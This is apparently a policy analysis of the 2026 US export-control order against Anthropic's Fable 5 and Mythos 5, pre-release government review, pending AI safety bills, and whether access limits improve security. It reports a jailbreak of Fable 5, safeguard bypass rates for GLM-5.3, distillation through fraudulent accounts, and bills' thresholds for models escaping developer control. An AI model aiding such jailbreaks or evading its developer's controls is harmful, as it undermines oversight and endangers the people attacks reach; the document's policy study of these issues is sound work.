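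The government could not simply borrow OFAC's approach for the Anthropic letter, because the EAR rest on a different statute and depend on the movement of items. OFAC also could not easily have issued the order itself. Harvard Law Review notes that OFAC has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. There is an existing emergency order on information technology, but the government designed it to keep risky foreign products out of the United States, not to stop American products from leaving.

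The Berman Amendment also limits sanctions law by preventing the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that the amendment protected Fable 5 and its outputs. OFAC's regulations generally confine the exemption to material that already exists when the transaction takes place, so it may not cover a reply that the model writes on request. The model itself exists beforehand, but the customer doesn't receive it.

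Section 4817, one of the two powers in the letter, does not let the Secretary control technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title, where the Berman Amendment appears. Harvard Law Review describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack, but this is right only for the other power, section 744.22. Section 4817 therefore has the sanctions exemption for information without the sanctions power over services. It is unclear how much this would help Anthropic, because the exemption has exceptions for some items under older export controls, and ECRA has since replaced most of the statute that those exceptions refer to.

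### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. BIS would no longer have to argue that a user in Toronto receives the model, or that a reply from the server releases it, but it would still have to show that the model is an item. BIS would also have to decide which items and users to cover, so the bill would not automatically require anyone to get a licence.

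Rozenshtein reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreign use of American online software. Mayer Brown argues that the bill counts against the government's reading, since Congress would not need to grant a power BIS already had. This inference is reasonable, but the bill is fairly weak evidence. Courts tend to give little weight to a later Congress's view of an earlier law, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. The bill's supporters were also concerned with rented chips, which raise a somewhat different question from access to a model. BIS's own opinions are better evidence of what the regulations meant.

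The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June, and SemiAnalysis still described it as expected legislation after the November chip rule.

### Six cases

Mayer Brown says the letter could be read broadly, so that remote use and internal work by foreign staff could both need a licence, or more narrowly, as aimed at the models' offensive outputs. The table applies a version of each reading to a model under a worldwide licence requirement like the one in the letter. The broad version treats any use of the model as an export, while the narrow version counts only transfers of the weights, source code or a reply that is itself controlled technology.

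| Case | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A French employee in San Francisco works on the weights | Licence needed | Licence needed if weights are technology, but not if they are object code |
| A nurse in Toronto sends prompts | Licence needed | No licence, unless a reply contains controlled technology |
| An Indian student in Ohio sends prompts | Licence needed, as a deemed export to India | No licence, with the same exception for replies |
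| An American in Lisbon sends prompts | Probably needed, because the location is abroad | No licence, unless a controlled reply leaves the United States |
| A US firm's AI agent does work for a German client | Probably needed if the client can direct the agent; unclear if the client only receives the finished work | Depends on whether the work contains controlled technology |
| A Hangzhou laboratory sends millions of prompts to train a copy | Licence needed | Disputed; the replies may together be technology for developing a model |

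The readings differ least on the French employee. Rozenshtein warns that even a control on weights alone could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and could make it harder for American developers to recruit abroad.

Whether the American in Lisbon can use the models without a licence depends on which test BIS applies. Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals, which would not include her. But the letter also covered exports of the models from the United States, and sending an item abroad is an export even if an American receives it. If every reply sends the model to Lisbon, her citizenship should make no difference, though she could fly home and use the same account without a licence.

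Agents are likely to cause the most trouble in practice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies may have to control indirect use through internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes prompts to a restricted model. Suppose an American accountant asks an agent to review a German client's books, then emails the client a report. The client has benefited from the model without using it, much as it would if the accountant had used a controlled computer in her office. If the client can type instructions to the agent on the firm's website, the client looks more like a foreign user. The accountant's firm might not know which model handled a request, because some software switches models automatically.

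The government's case is strongest when a laboratory collects millions of answers from a model to train its own. The definition of technology covers information necessary for the development of an item, which arguably includes those answers. They may not be necessary, though, if the laboratory could have used other training data.

It is also unclear who would be responsible. In the 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that when a hacker takes technology from a database, the hacker, not the unwitting victim, causes the release. By the same logic, a laboratory that used false accounts to copy a model would be the one making the unlicensed export. Anthropic could still be liable if it supplied access knowing what would happen, and its public complaints about distillation might make it harder to claim that it did not know.

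## Government review before release and when it amounts to a licence

Export controls govern what leaves a country, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether a company may release a model at all. The US government has a separate process for examining models before release. The government calls this process voluntary, but critics say it is effectively a licence. Here, a licence means permission to release a model, unlike the export licence that the June 2026 order required.

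### Four kinds of control over a release

- A licence required by statute makes a release illegal until the government approves it. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration says yes.
- A power to block lets a company release its product without asking, but the government can stop it later if it finds a specified danger. Car makers sell new models in the United States on this basis, and regulators can order a recall.
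- In a voluntary review, a company shows its model to officials, listens to their advice and can then release the model whatever they said.
- In a voluntary review backed by a threat, no law requires the company to take part, but officials have hinted that they may use some other power against a company that stays out or ignores the result.

The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when the regulator is slow. Suppose developers finish 20 frontier models in a year and the regulator can examine 12. A licence would delay the other eight until the regulator had examined them, while a power to block would let companies release them without any government examination.

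Some proposals fall between the two. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI, the civilian body that tests frontier models. Under this plan, CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would only be as effective as CAISI's staffing and tools allowed.

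A review backed by a threat is hard to tell from a voluntary one because the two look the same on paper. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young readers, thanked them for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Court treated its notices as censorship because distributors had good reason not to read them as advice. The case was about free speech and does not settle anything about AI models. But the Court looked at what officials did and how the recipients responded, which is also a sensible way to assess reviews of AI models.

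### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order behind the current review on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. A model that reaches a certain level on the test is a "covered frontier model".

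The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the standards institute that houses CAISI. The executive order does not mention CAISI itself.

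The test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the review.

Developers also cannot determine for themselves whether a model is covered, because the test is classified. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, says developers of models with significant cyber abilities should expect to have to ask the government. Asking begins the voluntary process, so a company has to enter that process to learn whether its model is covered.

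The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The public release may come well after that. If a developer planned to supply its partners on 1 March 2027 and everyone else on 1 April, the government could start testing on 30 January, 61 days before the public release. The executive order does not limit the time between the two releases.

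It also does not define "trusted partner". Developers and officials are supposed to choose the partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the text mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to covered models. This is presumably meant to give defenders a head start, as with Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The Treasury also has to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

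Section 3, which sets up the review, ends with a disclaimer that nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer stops officials from reading a licensing power into section 3, but does not forbid them to use another law. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers and adds that the executive order creates no rights enforceable in court. BIS therefore did not breach the terms of the executive order when it used export law against Anthropic ten days later, though its action made the word "voluntary" less convincing.

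### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day.

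It was still secret on 13 October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version seems to have appeared by early December.

Whether the framework limits sharing with foreign governments matters to US allies. The UK's AI Security Institute had already lost access to Fable 5 in the June shutdown. If the framework does limit sharing, British testers could be unable to examine the next model early, and they might never see the rule that excluded them.

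The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking test secret. If it published the test, developers could train models to score just under the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the agency most. These reasons do not explain why the review procedure is also secret, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review takes, how officials choose trusted partners or how a developer can contest a finding.

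### GPT-5.6 and the auditors' deadline

The best-documented case of a company holding back a model at the government's request is OpenAI's GPT-5.6, described in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. On 26 June, at their request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

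The wait was therefore about 12 days. The request came more than a month before the agencies finished the framework, so officials were either trying out the process or responding to something specific about the model. OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were, which does not necessarily mean that officials chose them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. ("SI" presumably stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) This demand is broader than Executive Order 14409, which offers developers a way to show their models to the government but does not ask them to have outsiders check the companies. Congress has passed no general law requiring such audits, so the deadline may depend on the same mixture of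 cooperation and pressure as the review. The White House's response to any developer without an auditor on 1 January will be useful evidence of how voluntary its requests are.

### Whether the review is a licence in effect

Adam Conner, who wrote the article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that it is. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks that the steps together did. His argument has roughly four premises:

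1. The government decides when a company may release a frontier model.
2. The government decides who gets the model early.
3. The government sets the standard that the model must meet.
4. A company that refuses to go along can expect punishment.

GPT-5.6 is good evidence for the premise about timing. OpenAI wanted an open launch but waited, then launched broadly once officials approved. The administration can reply that OpenAI chose to agree to its request. OpenAI did have reasons other than fear to agree. Government testers might find problems that its own staff had missed, and a launch with official approval is easier to defend if something goes wrong. But Altman's comments suggest that OpenAI would not have chosen the delay on its own.

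The evidence is mixed on who decides which organisations get early access. An annex to the Commerce Department's letter named the organisations that could use Mythos 5, so the government plainly chose them. Its role in choosing OpenAI's partners is less clear, and Executive Order 14409 describes a joint choice.

Conner may be overstating the premise about standards. Under the executive order, the agencies must decide which models are covered, but they don't have to set a safety standard for release. A review could end with suggestions and no standard that the model must meet. The unpublished framework may contain such a standard, but nobody outside the process can check.

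The argument depends mostly on the premise about punishment, because without it the other premises describe companies choosing to follow government advice. The main evidence for that premise is the June 2026 order and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler's remark to Congress that his agency had tools to use against companies that stayed out of the voluntary process. For Anthropic, at least, taking part is now close to compulsory, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick can restore the restrictions if the company stops cooperating.

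But Anthropic had taken part in a review before the order came. It says that the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that the order followed a jailbreak Amazon found afterwards. The case suggests that taking part in a review does not protect a company if officials later become alarmed. It is weaker evidence of how officials would treat a company that had only declined a review, and no developer seems to have tested this publicly.

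The threat could still work even if officials rarely carried it out, because a developer might fear losing customers after a shutdown. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day, so that a 12-day delay would cost $120 million. An 18-day shutdown, the length of the licence requirement for Fable 5, would cost $180 million in sales. If the developer also expected to lose $1 billion of business from customers who no longer trusted the service, the total would be $1.18 billion. A company that cared only about money should then accept the delay if it thought refusing carried more than about a 10 percent risk of a shutdown. Without the lost customers, the risk would have to exceed about 67 percent.

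The order's doubtful legal basis would not help the company much in the short run, because it would lose sales while waiting for a court to rule.

The threat works less well against a developer that publishes its weights, because BIS would have to act before the release. The developer might still worry about its other products. A review before release is also most useful in this case, because officials will not be able to restrict the weights afterwards.

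On this evidence, the review works much like a licence for a company that sells worldwide access to a closed model, which is how the leading American developers earn their money. Hashim makes a similar point in passing, saying that a Senate bill requiring approval for each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. But a company that launches without approval breaks no law and faces no penalty unless BIS or another agency acts. A statutory licence would be stricter in that respect but better for developers in others, because an applicant can usually read the standard, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. The conclusion depends heavily on two companies' experience in June. If a single developer openly declined a review and faced no consequences, Conner's case would be considerably weaker.

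Conner's deeper objection is to secrecy and one-man control. He imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or delaying a model to help a competitor in which the President's family had invested. He gives no evidence that either has happened, but without published rules, outsiders would find it hard to tell if one did. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give the President a temporary power to restrict models. He wants that power to come with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

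### Anthropic's case for a power to block models

Anthropic has also asked Congress to create a power to block dangerous models. The company says it has promoted the idea since June as part of its "Advanced AI Framework". In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms.

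The general case for such a power is good. Export law does little about Americans who use a dangerous model at home, or about a model that a company uses only in its American offices with American staff. Voluntary review does not cover developers that decline to take part. A statute could cover all these cases and set out how much danger justifies an order.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models periodically, and would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the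 evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This is plausible if the new threshold replaces looser powers. Lutnick's June letter did not have to predict a specific number of deaths, but a regulator bound by the draft would need evidence of an imminent disaster, which might not exist until people had used the model for weeks.

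The high bar would also protect Anthropic. If its description of Amazon's jailbreak is accurate, a few minor and known software flaws would have caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and the government could not have used this power against Fable 5. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates responded angrily (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

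### The bills in Congress

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators from both parties were preparing to introduce a safety bill within days (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A few days later, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three separate efforts in the Senate: Kennedy's bill, Josh Hawley's safety bill, and Bernie Sanders' proposal to ban superintelligence, none of which had a date for a vote.

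Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier bills in early December. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim calls the only bipartisan bill at present. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

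The table compares them with Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER details come mainly from the July version, as set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | FRONTIER | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
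| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent verifiers | Registered independent evaluators |
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties for bigger companies | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Release of an advanced model | Periodic evaluation of a developer and its frontier models |
| Standard | Expected benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Safety standards set by the government | Government approval | No imminent risk above the harm threshold |
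| Power to block | Emergency orders of 45 or 90 days | Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency halt | No release without approval | Only for an imminent risk above the harm threshold |
| State law | July version bars some new state rules; revised version leaves stronger state laws alone | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Overrides some state laws |

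MONITOR is a true licence. FRONTIER combines compulsory assessment with a power to block. SAFE is closer to a licence than FRONTIER is because every model must meet a government standard, but a developer would not necessarily need formal approval for each release.

According to Hashim, SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of its research, which would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. These limits would affect a company even if it never released the model.

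### How FRONTIER's emergency orders would work

The July version of FRONTIER would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in Anthropic's draft, the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It must come from a single incident in which the model helps with a weapon, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

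The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would expire after 45 days. Before issuing it, he would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. A final order would require a written finding with reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Together, the two orders could keep a model offline for 135 days before any renewal, compared with 18 days for the June order.

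The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal that court's decision. Congress would receive a copy of every order. SAFE's sponsors also promise "due process" and "targeted emergency authority" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

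These rules would have changed the June dispute. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence, whereas even a provisional order under FRONTIER must describe the danger with "reasonable particularity" and list any fix that would end it. The Secretary could have limited the order to particular users or channels, such as accounts that Anthropic had not verified. But the rules also give a cautious Secretary a reason not to publish methods for assessing a risk, because he must apply any he has published before making his finding.

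It is less clear who would have won. Anthropic's main defence was that other models, including one that anyone can download, could do what Fable 5 had done. Under FRONTIER, help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic. But the separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source *other than* a foundation model (a general-purpose model like Fable 5 or Kimi). The government could argue that Congress did not want a model's risks to be excused because another model poses the same risks. The two sides would also have disagreed about whether a jailbreak that produced a few minor flaws revealed a catastrophic risk.

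A licence would not have avoided the dispute either. Amazon found the jailbreak after the launch, so officials might well have approved Fable 5 under MONITOR before anyone knew of the problem. A licensing system still needs a way to act on what people learn after approval.

### Which developers the bills would cover, and who would test

FRONTIER places its heaviest duties on "very large" developers, which are companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They must hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it.

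The revenue test leaves an odd gap in routine verification. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion of investors' money and earned $40 million would count as neither large nor very large, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world. It would still have to publish a report on each new model it deployed, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it, but no verifier would routinely examine its work.

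The new Under Secretary could raise the training threshold above 10^26 operations but not lower it. As training methods improve, dangerous abilities may appear in models trained with fewer operations, and those models would not count as frontier models until Congress changed the law.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* defends FRONTIER's reliance on private verifiers. The think tank argues that outside specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Most developers would therefore not need a licence themselves under FRONTIER.

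The verifier's independence is weak because it relies on a handful of companies for work. In the July version, it is also immune from almost all lawsuits, except those for wilful misconduct, if a model it approved causes a catastrophe, though it can lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to be unsafe. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

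SAFE takes that route, but it needs staff who understand frontier models and would accept government pay. FRONTIER also needs a capable office to supervise the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the act for doing little to establish that office.

Advocacy groups have focused on making the rules binding. In a September letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), organisations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for government standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". FRONTIER would meet the demand for audits, but Hashim notes that the revised version still contains no binding federal safety standards.

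SAFE would meet both demands, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment. The emergency halting power would take effect almost immediately. Even if Congress passed SAFE on 1 March 2027, which seems optimistic for a discussion draft, the delayed measures would not begin until September 2028. Until then, the government could use its new power to block models but would still depend on the existing voluntary review to find the dangerous ones.

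A new statute might not prevent another order like the one in June. The July version of FRONTIER makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But in the June letter, BIS gave a different reason: foreign military-intelligence users might obtain the models. BIS could give that reason again and argue that the new limits did not apply. To close that gap, Congress would have to also restrict what BIS can do under export law, or adopt Conner's suggestion and apply the same disclosure and court review to every order against a model, whatever power the government used.

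## Whether restricting access to models improves security

The security argument for the June 2026 order is that keeping foreign persons away from a model denies adversaries a capability they could not otherwise get soon. An order can be lawful and still fail at this. The argument depends on four conditions:

1. The capability is unique, so an adversary cannot get it from another model.
2. The restriction holds, so an adversary cannot get around it.
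3. The delay is useful, because defenders do something with the time.
4. The costs to defenders and allies are smaller than the gain.

There are good measurements for the first condition. The evidence on the second comes largely from one company, and the evidence on the last two is mostly anecdotal.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An adversary who cannot use a closed American model can download an open-weight one, so a restriction can delay the adversary by at most roughly the time that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag in days by looking back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high as each open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general measure of capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro,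 was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by one day each day since. It will fall again when someone releases a stronger open model. Laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

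Raschka's figures also allow a rough estimate for Fable 5. The first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score was Fable 5.1, released in September, so Kimi scored higher than the original Fable 5. By 4 November at the latest, anyone could download a model that beat Fable 5 on this index, so even a perfect restriction from launch day would have denied adversaries that level of general ability for at most 148 days.

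Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private ones may be a better guide to the capabilities an attacker would get.

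For security, a model's hacking ability matters more than its general ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the strongest open-weight model on Barry is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result the firm had recorded from an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

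Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, but CAISI, the US government's testing body, also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

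An adversary might also turn to another closed model. Krikorian reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in three. Ten tries are too few to show a difference between the models. Anthropic's own tests also suggested that weaker models could do what Amazon's jailbreak had gotten Fable 5 to do. The argument that adversaries can't get the same abilities elsewhere is therefore strongest for the unrestricted abilities of Mythos 5, and even there it will probably hold for less than a year.

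### Company bans by region and ownership

Anthropic was already turning away many foreign customers before the June order. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) said that, for national security reasons, the company did not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The ban on subsidiaries depends on ownership, as the November chip rule does. Most of the people newly excluded by the June order were therefore people Anthropic had been willing to serve, such as the nurse in Toronto.

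Resellers evade these bans by opening accounts under false identities and selling access to customers in barred countries. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. The company now requires the holders of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity.

Some of the people who get past access restrictions give the government reason to worry. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another case, Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had loaded surveillance data about a single person. These cases support Commerce Secretary Howard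 Lutnick's concern about diversion. But the Russian group used older, weaker Claude models, which his order left online, and Moonshot sent most of the requests Anthropic examined to one of those models.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls need a physical chokepoint, which an online service lacks. The order did not stop an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer abroad. The restriction worked in June mainly because Anthropic blocked Americans as well. A working nationality filter would probably have let more foreign users through, since resellers could have switched to accounts in American names.

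BIS could not police access to a large AI service by itself. If it spent the entire $301 million it has requested for enforcement on checking a service with 200 million users, it would have about $1.50 per user. It would have to rely on the company to do the checking.

BIS has also made little recent use of the Entity List, its ordinary tool against particular adversaries. S&P Global reports that by July, the pause in adding names to the list was the longest since 2008. The pause may reflect caution about relations with China more than a shortage of staff, in which case a bigger budget would not end it. Being on the list did not stop Zhipu from developing GLM-5.3.

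### What is known about distillation

A laboratory that gets around an access ban can train its own model on the restricted model's answers. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's September figures were much higher, perhaps partly because it had linked more accounts to the companies by then.

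| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

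The daily averages assume that the first two campaigns ran for the full three months. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. If Claude's replies averaged 1,000 tokens, Alibaba collected about 150 billion tokens, 15 times the 10 billion tokens in the earlier example of a useful copy. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts from resellers, and MiniMax of running its own reselling service through a shell company.

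On 8 September, US agencies including the National Security Agency also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

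DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and in June Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and says developers often distil their own models. Tian's point that the practice is common doesn't answer the charge about fake accounts. However, outsiders cannot inspect the records Anthropic used to identify the companies, and Anthropic would benefit from rules that burden its competitors.

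Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. The number of exchanges indicates only how much effort a laboratory put into distillation, and the laboratory might have reached a similar result with other data.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model. Anthropic saw no attempts against the Mythos models, which it offers only to selected organisations. Safeguards and restricted access therefore seem to have worked, at least as far as Anthropic could detect. But Zhipu still released the strongest open hacking model to date, which suggests that protecting one company's model does little while a competitor's similar model has weaker protection.

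### Whether the delay is useful

The best evidence that delay helps comes from Project Glasswing, which limited access to Mythos Preview without an export control. Fasano and colleagues say its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had similar models. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, reports that a single release of the Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs that the model had found. He opposed the June order but accepts that an export control can provide "friction and time".

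The time gained by restricting access is useful only if people repair the flaws they find. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6 percent. If those repairs took two months, the rest would take about two and a half years at the same pace. The pace probably rose later, because maintainers need time to respond to a report, but many of the flaws could easily remain unpatched after a delay of five to seven months.

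This also makes it very important who gets access during the delay. Glasswing gave defenders the model and kept it from most other people. The June order took Mythos 5 away from both groups, and the second letter, two weeks later, restored it only to American organisations and their staff.

### The costs to defenders, researchers and allies

The order's terms restricted people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed. Christakis points out in *The Anthropic episode* that the terms covered a French specialist protecting critical infrastructure but not an American cybercriminal. The shutdown affected both, along with many ordinary users. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals in his country had been piloting the model.

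Nobody has published an estimate of how much defensive work the shutdown prevented. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so for 18 days defenders lost only Fable 5's advantage over the next best tool. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, notes that defenders find, fix and test code every day. The new classifier's false alarms may therefore hinder them more over time than the shutdown did.

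The order could also have done serious damage inside American laboratories. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would bar most engineers from using their own models. This overstates the effect, because foreign-born staff who are citizens or permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. If half of the foreign-born staff were in either group, the ban would exclude up to 35 percent of technical staff, which would still make it very hard to develop or repair a model.

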